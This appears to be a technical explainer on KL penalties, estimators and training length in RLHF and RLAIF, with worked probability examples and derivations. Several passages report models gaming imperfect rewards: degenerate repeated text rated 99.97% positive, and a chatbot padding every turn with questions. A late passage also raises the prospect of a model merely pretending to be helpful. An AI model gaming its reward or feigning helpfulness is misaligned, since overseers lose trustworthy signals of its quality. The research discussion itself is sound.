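# KL penalties and step counts in RLHF and RLAIF: how they are chosen and what they do to a model

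## What RLHF and RLAIF do, and the two settings that limit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a separate model learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the separate model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI system makes the comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

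The learned score only approximates what people value, and a model trained hard enough to maximize it can score higher without giving better responses. Developers therefore limit training with two settings: a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and a cap on the number of training steps.

### One prompt through the pipeline

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the problem with training a model only this way as an objective mismatch, because predicting text well is a different goal from doing what a user wants. Given the prompt "Why does bread rise?", a model trained only to predict text might reasonably continue with a list of more questions about baking.

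Supervised fine-tuning corrects the worst of this. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. Suppose the fine-tuned model has only two possible answers to the bread question. It gives a short one, "Because of the yeast", with probability 0.8, and a fuller one, "Yeast gives off gas, and the dough traps it", with probability 0.2.

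Next, a labeler reads both answers and marks the better one, producing a preference label. To get more comparisons from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt and counted every pair in the ranking as a comparison. In RLAIF, another model is given the prompt and candidate answers and makes the choice instead, and the later stages can stay the same.

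The choice of judge matters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran some of their experiments with a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and was a much cruder judge than the language models that now supply AI feedback. When people compared the results, they preferred the model trained on human labels in 77% of cases.

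The labels go into training a reward model, which gives any response y to a prompt x a numerical score r(x, y). In the standard version, the difference between two scores predicts how likely a labeler is to prefer one response to the other:

P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If the fuller answer about bread scores 1 and the short one scores 0, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the fuller answer is about 73%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues matched the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of new labelers 69.6% of the time. Part of the error comes from disagreement among the labelers, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

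The last stage is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model and the actions are its responses, so π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) raises the probability of responses that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Nobody needs to label these responses, so this stage can use many of them. For the bread question, training raises the probability of the fuller answer from 0.2 to perhaps 0.6, and then further if nothing limits the change.

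### Episodes, batches and updates

An episode is one sampled response and its score. A batch is the set of episodes that the training system collects before it changes the model's weights, and an update is one change to those weights. Papers use "step" for any of the three, so a step count means little unless the reader knows which one is being counted.

The same number of episodes can produce very different numbers of updates. The summarization runs in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) last one million episodes in batches of 512, with four updates per batch. That makes about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates. The dataset has only 116,722 prompts, so each is used eight or nine times, with a new response each time. The runs in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) use GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each of several responses to the same prompt with their average. They collect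 1,024 responses per batch and make one update before discarding the batch. At that rate, a million episodes would give fewer than 1,000 updates.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

To penalise movement one needs a fixed point and a measure. The fixed point is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, though Lambert, in *Regularization*, notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which averages a log ratio over the policy's own responses:

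KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), summed over all responses y

For the bread question, the reference model gives the short answer with probability 0.8 and the fuller one with probability 0.2. After some training, the policy gives the short answer with probability 0.4 and the fuller one with probability 0.6.

- Short answer: 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.8) = 0.4 × (−0.693) = −0.277
- Fuller answer: 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.2) = 0.6 × 1.099 = 0.659

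The sum is 0.38 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.33, which is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one. The order used here most heavily penalises a policy that favours responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. A policy that always gave the short answer would have a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, compared with 1.61 for one that always gave the fuller answer.

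Real runs go much further. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to a KL divergence of 10 nats. At that point a typical response (by geometric mean) is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

### The penalised reward

Training then maximises the reward model's score minus a charge for the log ratio:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy gives the short answer a probability of 0.4 and the fuller answer 0.6. The fuller answer's reward after the penalty is 1 − 0.1 × 1.099, or about 0.89. The short answer's reward rises by about 0.07 because it is now less likely than it was under the reference model. Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence.

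For any β above zero, this objective's best policy has an exact formula, which Lambert and Ziegler et al. both give. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The results for the bread question are below, with the last row showing the best policy when there is no penalty.

| β | Best policy's probability of the fuller answer | KL divergence (nats) |
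|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

When β is very large, training has almost no effect because the best policy is nearly identical to the reference model. When β = 0, only the score matters, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however unlikely that response is under the reference model. This does no harm if the only options are two sensible answers, but a real policy chooses among a vast number of token sequences, and some of them will score well for reasons unrelated to quality.

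Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the KL penalty, rewarding it for continuing passages from novels in a positive tone, and printed samples of its output. One continuation begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the same string appears after unrelated passages. The sentiment classifier that supplied the reward rated this model's output 99.97% likely to be positive.

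Removing the penalty does not always have this result. *Right in the Right Way* used no penalty for bug fixing or for Countdown-Code, a search-heavy task. For story generation, it used a small one (β = 0.001) because Llama models did not train stably without it.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Earlier reinforcement learning work had used a uniform distribution or the agent's own policy from the previous iteration as the prior. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead used a trained generative model, a neural network that wrote melodies. They wanted the melodies to follow some rules of music theory, which they had turned into a hand-written reward. They knew the rules were incomplete, so they kept a fixed copy of the network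 and penalised divergence from it. A constant c in their objective set the balance between reward and penalty, as β does now, and they presented results at c = 0.5 because those melodies sounded best to them.

They also trained a version on the rules alone. By the end, the original network gave that version's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. Training on the rules alone had therefore erased nearly everything the network had learned from real songs.

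Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the method to chatbots. They rewarded the chatbot largely for signs of enjoyment in human users' replies, such as positive sentiment, longer messages and laughter, and also for asking questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and filled every turn to the maximum length, with phrases like "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Human raters scored the penalised models clearly higher than the unpenalised ones, but not higher than the original chatbot. In this experiment, the penalty prevented damage from the rewards but did not make them a good measure of conversation.

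This chatbot learned from a fixed set of past conversations and could not try out new replies. The penalty was justified partly because such a system overrates replies it has no data about. Ziegler and colleagues, who credit both earlier papers, instead let the policy generate new responses throughout training and scored them with a reward model learned from human comparisons. This approach became standard, and according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

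### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for including the KL penalty. One is that it acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping responses varied. The penalty splits into two terms: −β log π(y|x), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses, and +β log π_ref(y|x), which rewards it for responses to which the reference model gives high probability. The first term isn't enough by itself. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model with an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, it also wrote gibberish, though slightly more varied. The printed samples are few and come from one task, but they leave little doubt that the pull towards the reference model was the main thing keeping the text coherent there.

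The penalty is also meant to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. A reward model is typically trained on responses from the reference model or something close to it, so as the policy moves away, the reward model scores text unlike anything in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to mitigate overoptimization, in which further training raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. Another remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons of the current policy's output and retrain the reward model on them. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times this way in some runs, which seemed to help with summarization but made no difference to the simpler style tasks.

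The remaining reason applies only to those style tasks, where the penalty is part of the task definition. Labelers picked the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Changing β here changes what the model is supposed to do, as well as how strongly training keeps it close to the starting model.

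A bug in the same project showed that although a KL penalty can keep text close to ordinary language, the quality of the text still depends on the reward. A code change reversed the sign of the reward while the training still pulled the policy towards natural language. The researchers had told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings. By the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing only sexually explicit text, though it was not gibberish.

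### Two settings and one result

The best-policy formula describes where training would end if it went on long enough, but real runs often stop well before that point. Because the sentiment classifier was a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the highest score attainable at a given KL divergence and compare their policies with it. After two million episodes there was still a significant gap, which longer training largely closed. So β influences the endpoint, but how close a policy gets to it depends partly on the length of the run. A run with a low β that is stopped early can finish at the same KL divergence as a run with a higher β that continues until it converges.

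Developers cannot choose either setting by maximising the objective. KL divergence is never negative, so for any given policy the penalised reward is highest when β is zero, and choosing β this way would remove the penalty. The objective also has no term for the number of training steps, so more training counts as an improvement as long as the penalised reward keeps rising. A reason to stop sooner has to come from elsewhere, such as a human evaluation or a budget.

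Published values of β vary widely. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists 0.05, also for Reddit posts. The runs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used 0.001, chosen after a series of hyperparameter scans. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling both β and every score leaves the best policy unchanged.

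Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and number of episodes, differing only in their random seed, sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which they still had to choose.

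## How the KL penalty is calculated and applied

In the bread question, we could add up every possible response one by one. A real language model can produce far too many responses for that, so training code estimates the KL divergence from responses the policy just sampled. Developers choose a formula for the estimate and where to put it in the training objective. Some combinations penalise the policy much less than you would expect from β, and one does not penalise it at all.

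### One response through the code

Suppose the policy answers "Yeast gives off gas." and each word and the full stop count as one token. After sampling the response, the code runs it once through the policy and once through the reference model, as in the example code that Lambert prints. At every position, each model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The code picks out the probability of the token that the policy actually sampled, takes the logarithm, and subtracts the reference model's figure from the policy's. With made-up probabilities, the result might look like this:

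| Token | Policy | Reference model | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.099 |
| gives | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.223 |
| off | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.054 |
| gas | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.288 |
| . | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.511 |

The log ratios add up to 1.04 nats, so the whole response is about 2.8 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. In the penalised reward, β multiplies this total. A single response gives only a rough estimate of the KL divergence, and averaging over a batch gives a better one.

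### In the reward or in the loss

In the usual PPO form, the code subtracts the penalty from the reward. Each token receives −β times its log ratio, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. If β is 0.1 and the score is 1, "Yeast" gets −0.11, the full stop gets 1.05, and the five rewards add up to 0.90. The code treats these rewards as fixed numbers and changes the weights to make well-rewarded tokens more probable. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) call PPO's handling of the KL constraint ad hoc, but their alternative optimised the penalised reward only about as well as PPO did.

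GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The reward alone then determines which responses training favours. The KL estimate is a separate term, which the software differentiates to work out how a small change in each weight would alter it.

Whether the two placements of the penalty are interchangeable depends on the formula used to estimate the KL divergence. Jaques and colleagues suggested in their 2019 chatbot paper that the placements might be interchangeable.

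### Three estimators

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes three formulas for estimating it. Each uses the ratio u = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x), where y is a response sampled from the policy. Training code usually applies them to one token at a time.

- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½ (log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

The first estimator is the log ratio from the table above. It is unbiased because its average over the policy's responses is, by definition, the KL divergence. But its values vary widely from sample to sample, and when the two models are close, about half of them are negative, even though KL divergence is never negative.

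Squaring the log ratio makes every sample positive, whichever model gives the response the higher probability. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the average of k2 as half the variance of the log ratio plus half the square of the KL divergence. This average is not exactly the KL divergence, but Schulman shows that it comes close when the two models are similar.

Schulman gets k3 by adding u − 1 to k1, which is −log u. The average of u over the policy's responses is Σ π · (π_ref / π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so u − 1 averages zero and adding it leaves the average of k1 unchanged. It also cancels much of the scatter, because u − 1 is positive wherever −log u is negative. Because log u is never greater than u − 1, k3 is never negative.

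The bread question with two answers shows the difference. The policy again gives the answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the true KL divergence is 0.382 nats.

| Estimator | Value for the short answer | Value for the fuller answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.693 | 1.099 | 0.382 | 0.878 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.603 | 0.458 | 0.178 |
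| k3 | 0.307 | 0.432 | 0.382 | 0.061 |

Here k2 is 20% too high on average, while k3 is correct on average and has about a fourteenth of k1's standard deviation. Schulman compared the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. When the true divergence was 0.5, k2's bias rose to 25%, and k3 was only slightly less noisy than k1.

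Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this does not hold when the two distributions differ a lot in their tails. If the policy almost never gives a response that the reference model gives often, u is occasionally very large, and the variance of k3 can be infinite.

Ouyang and colleagues used k1 in the reward. DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, used k3 in the loss and justified that choice with Schulman's result that k3 is unbiased.

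### Why an unbiased estimate can have the wrong gradient

A penalty affects training through its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the penalty fastest. The weights affect KL divergence by setting both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy samples that response. Code that differentiates an estimate on already sampled responses captures only the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) warned that this mistake might affect open-source libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct.

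For any unbiased estimate k, the full gradient has two terms, where E means the average over the policy's responses:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y|x)]

Putting k in the loss supplies the first term, and putting it in the reward supplies the second. For the bread question, the gradient comes down to how fast the KL divergence rises with the probability of the fuller answer. The correct rate is 1.792, and the six combinations give these rates:

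| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.792 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.363 | 1.792 |
| k3 | 0.125 | 1.667 |

Putting k1 in the loss applies no penalty. Making the fuller answer more probable raises its log ratio and lowers the short answer's, and these changes cancel exactly when each is weighted by how often the policy gives that answer. The reference model therefore has no effect on the gradient, and the term adds only noise, whatever the value of β.

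Both k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. Liu and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent when the responses come from the current policy.

Using k3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, comes close in this example but follows the gradient of a different quantity, KL(π_ref‖π), with the two models swapped. (This is the reverse KL divergence in Tang and Munos's terminology and the forward one in most other papers.) The whole restraining effect of k3 in the loss comes from the u − 1 term, which Schulman added to reduce noise.

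Liu and colleagues compare the two penalties by the coefficient each applies to a sampled response. Training lowers the response's probability if the coefficient is positive and raises it if the coefficient is negative.

| Policy's probability ÷ reference model's | Correct coefficient | Coefficient with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
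| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

With k3 in the loss, the push against a response that the policy overuses never exceeds 1, while the pull towards one that it has almost stopped producing has no limit. This poorly suits a penalty meant to discourage text that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose that at some position the policy gives probability 0.9 to a token that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other tokens in the same proportions as the reference model. The ordinary KL divergence at that position is 12.1 nats, and the KL divergence with the two models swapped is 2.3. If the token's chance under the reference model were one in a billion, the ordinary divergence would rise to 18.3 and the swapped one would still be 2.3.

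The swapped penalty also has a different best policy, and Tang and Munos give a formula for it. For the bread question with β at 0.5, the best policy gives the fuller answer with probability 0.65 under either penalty. When β is 0.1, that probability is 0.9998 under the ordinary penalty and 0.92 under the swapped one. The swapped figure is lower because that penalty strongly pulls the policy back towards responses it has almost stopped giving, which keeps the short answer in use.

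Applying the penalty one token at a time in the loss causes another error, because it ignores how the choice of each token affects which tokens come later, and so their log ratios. Tang and Munos show that the full gradient gives each token the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. In "Yeast gives off gas.", the word "gas" has a log ratio of 0.29, but adding the log ratio of the full stop brings the sum to −0.22, so the penalty changes sign. Subtracting the penalty from the reward avoids this error, since reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that follow it. With k2 in the loss, the error remains if the code works token by token, because the proof of equivalence by Liu and colleagues treats the whole response as a single action.

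### What the choice does in training runs

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and compared using k3 in the loss with using the correct gradient. At β = 0.001, both methods reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, probably because the two directions of KL divergence are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which started far from it, purely by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, but k3 in the loss made little progress.

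Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with k1 in the loss and β at 0.5. As their proof predicts, its training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty. Putting k2 or k3 in the loss did limit how far the policy moved from the reference model, and k2 limited it more.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with four values of β. With k3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every value. With k1 in the loss, training was sometimes unstable, which they attribute to the added noise. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

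Of the two, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. These figures don't establish that the correct gradient caused the improvement, because some of it may come from a weaker penalty. The same β can impose a weaker penalty in one form than in the other, and accuracy rose as β fell under both. Shah and colleagues tracked entropy and the swapped KL divergence during training, but neither explained the gap.

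*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the KL estimators on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. Training was unstable with k3 because its exponential term magnifies errors in the estimated log-probabilities. Training with k2 was smooth.

### When the responses come from an older policy

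All of this assumes that the current policy generated the responses. Training systems often make several updates on one batch, so after the first update, the responses come from an older version of the policy, π_old. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under π_old. A penalty inside the reward gets the same correction, but Liu and colleagues found that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit the correction.

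In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a corrected version of k3 for the loss:

(π / π_old) · (u − 1 − log u)

The weight accounts for the age of the responses and also corrects the gradient. Once π_old is fixed, the sampling no longer depends on the parameters being trained, and the effect that ordinary differentiation misses is now in the ratio π / π_old, which the software can differentiate. The gradient therefore contains both terms, which for the bread question are 0.125 and 1.667 and add up to the correct 1.792. This works even when the old and current policies are identical, because a ratio equal to 1 still changes when the parameters change.

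DeepSeek says it made the change because the uncorrected gradient puts very large weights on tokens that have become much less probable than they are under the reference model. It reports that the resulting noisy updates degraded samples and destabilised training. DeepSeek also describes three other changes meant to stabilise training, so the stability of its runs cannot be credited to this one alone.

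The correction makes the gradient right for each token, given the text before it. Making it right for a whole response would require multiplying the ratios for all its tokens, but Shah and colleagues point out that this product varies too much to be useful for long responses. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weights each form of the penalty needs when the responses come from an older policy.

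### Why equal values of β can mean different penalties

Some training code sums the KL estimate over the tokens of a response, and some averages it. If a 24-token response and a 1,000-token response each have a total KL of 8 nats, their averages are 0.33 and 0.008 nats per token. With β at 0.1, summing gives both responses a penalty of 0.8, while averaging gives the short one a penalty of 0.033 and the long one 0.0008.

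If each token instead diverges by the same amount, as it might when the policy's style has shifted throughout, the sum grows with response length. At 0.01 nats per token, the sum is 0.24 nats for 24 tokens and 10 nats for 1,000, while the average is 0.01 for both. A summed penalty can therefore favour short responses in a way that an averaged one does not.

The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* divides each response's total by its number of tokens, and Shah and colleagues divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch. These divisions apply to both the reward term and the penalty, so they do not by themselves change the balance between the two. The balance does change with where the penalty is placed. In the PPO form, the first token of a 1,000-token response carries the penalty for everything after it, which is 0.8 in the example above. In the GRPO form, it carries only its own share, about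 0.0008. The practical gap is smaller than a thousandfold because PPO subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, which removes any penalty common to all responses.

The penalty's relative strength also depends on the scale of the reward. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO implementations typically combine the reward and the penalty before rescaling, which preserves the balance between them. GRPO rescales only the reward, dividing it by the standard deviation of rewards across responses to the same prompt.

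Suppose eight responses to a mathematics problem each earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the rewards relative to the penalty. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the rewards triple. The effective strength of β therefore varies by prompt. If all eight are correct, every response earns the average, so the reward term is zero and only the penalty acts. Some versions of GRPO avoid this rescaling, including the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

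### PPO's clipping is a different limit

PPO and GRPO also restrain the policy through clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Clipping limits how much the policy changes while it learns from one batch. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy sampled the batch. Once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token that did better than expected, or falls below 1 − ε for one that did worse, the reward no longer pushes it further in that direction. A common value for ε is 0.2.

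Clipping compares the policy with its state at the start of each batch, not with the reference model, so small permitted changes can accumulate. If a token's probability starts at 0.001 and grows by 20% per batch, it passes 0.5 after 35 batches without leaving the clipping range. By then its log ratio to the starting model is 6.4 nats, and only the KL penalty has measured any of that movement.

Clipping also has no effect in runs that make a single update per batch, because the ratio is still exactly 1 when the update is made. With several updates, the placement of the penalty matters. Clipping can switch off a penalty inside the reward along with the rest of the reward, but GRPO's separate KL term is outside the clipped expression and still acts on those tokens.

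KL divergence can also measure how far the policy has moved from a recent version of itself, so a "KL constraint" in a paper may not refer to the reference model. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) shows that capping the k3 estimate between the current and old policies is equivalent to clipping the ratio, if the limits are chosen to match. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a similar measure to ignore the reward for a worse-than-average response when the policy has moved too far from the version that wrote it.

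## What the penalised objective assumes

For any β above zero, exactly one policy maximises the penalised reward. Its formula appeared earlier without proof. The short proof shows what a developer assumes when expecting a real run to produce that policy.

### Deriving the best policy

For a prompt x, the average penalised reward of any policy q is:

J(q) = Σ q(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( q(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

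Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)] )

The products in square brackets do not usually add up to one. Calling their sum Z and dividing each product by it gives a probability distribution, π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the previous line gives:

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖π*)

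Z does not depend on q, and KL divergence is zero only when two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique maximiser of J. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives essentially this proof. It also covers models that cannot represent π*, for which maximising J means finding the representable policy with the smallest KL(q‖π*).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. When β is 1, the formula multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing these by their sum, 2.38, gives the row for β = 1 below.

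| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.4 |

At β = 1, the best policy's penalised reward is 1.55 − 0.68, or 0.87. A policy that always gave C would get the full reward of 3, but its penalty would be log 20, or 2.996. Its penalised reward would therefore be about 0.004, which is less than the untrained reference model's 0.40.

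The reward and β enter the formula only as r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on π* as dividing β by ten. If the rewards were 0, 10 and 30 and β stayed at 1, the best policy would give an answer other than C only about once in a hundred million times. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change π*, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor.

### When the reward is only right or wrong

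Some training uses a verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as whether the final answer is correct or a test passes. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. With such a reward, a very small β differs sharply from β = 0.

Suppose the reference model gets a mathematics problem wrong 90% of the time and reaches the right answer by three methods, with probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. As β approaches zero, π*'s probability of a wrong answer approaches zero, and its probabilities of using the three methods approach 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This limit is the reference model conditioned on success, so correct responses keep their relative frequencies. The limit's KL divergence from the reference model is −log 0.1, or about 2.3 nats.

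When β is zero, every policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward of 1, including one that uses only the rarest method and has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Any positive β breaks the tie in favour of the conditioned reference model. Without a penalty, the resulting policy depends on how training proceeds.

### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis fits new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. Here the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the updated distribution.

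In their derivation, e^r is the probability that a response counts as optimal, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting 3 from each reward in the example meets this condition without changing π*. At β = 1, the probabilities of being optimal are then 0.05 for A, 0.14 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying them by the prior and rescaling gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, as before. Halving β squares these probabilities, which has the same effect as two independent observations of the same evidence. At β = 0.1, the update is as strong as one from ten such observations.

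Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, which they argue would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A language model should represent a range of responses, and with the penalty, the target of training is a distribution over responses. They also distinguish between training that fails because π* is the wrong target and training that fails because the trained policy does not come close to π*.

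Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. They say that maximising reward without the penalty makes text degenerate, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results by minimising a KL divergence in the opposite direction. The claim about degeneration is weaker than it was in 2022, because some later runs on tasks such as bug fixing have used no penalty. They acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings. It also doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in an experiment by other researchers.

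### Is the penalty only an optimisation aid?

Some alignment researchers reject the Bayesian reading. They think a good policy picks whichever output looks best, and they see no reason for it to choose at random. Someone looking for the shortest path through a maze gains nothing from a model that spreads its probability over several short paths. A developer who wants ten different attempts at a problem can reward each attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones failed. On this view, the penalty is a stopgap that keeps the policy exploring and slows its movement enough for the reward model to keep up.

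Defenders of the Bayesian reading reply that nobody should expect a perfect reward, especially for a goal as hard to check as telling the truth. Human-written text already reflects much of people's knowledge and values. If the policy stays close to that text, the reward only has to supply corrections, and the reward model only has to work on similar text. Korbak and colleagues add that a full distribution shows how uncertain a model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

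Much of this disagreement is about what the model is for. Staying close to human text is part of the goal if the model is meant to predict what people would write under some condition, but if it is meant to make decisions, staying close is useful only insofar as it improves those decisions.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a series of posts by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, depends on the second case. Its plan for safer AI is to use models that predict the world and get useful work from them by conditioning their predictions. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces such a predictor rather than, for example, an agent with goals. If Korbak and colleagues' result held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

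Even then, developers would not know which condition they had imposed. Rewarding helpfulness could lead the model to predict the responses of a helpful AI, but it could equally lead it to predict those of an AI pretending to be helpful. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that models trained with reinforcement learning often lose variety in ways that π* would not, which suggests they may differ from π* in other ways too.

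*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* criticises the wider idea of treating reinforcement learning as inference. It shows that a popular version can do badly on very simple problems in which an agent must balance earning reward against learning about its surroundings, though a small modification fixes this. The criticism matters less when a reward model scores a single response immediately than when a model must search the web or use tools before it receives a reward.

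### Does the run converge?

The derivation identifies the best policy but not the path training takes towards it. The three-response example shows how much that path matters. A toy policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, trained with β set to zero and very small, exact gradient steps, would eventually always give C. If training stops when the policy's KL divergence reaches 0.68 nats, it gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.19, 0.48 and 0.33.

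The best policy for β = 1 has the same KL divergence but probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The gradient depends on how often the policy already gives each response, so B, which starts out five times as common as C, gets ahead early in training. No value of β would make the stopped policy optimal, because the change in the odds between A and B matches a β of about 0.51 and the change between A and C matches a β of about 0.95.

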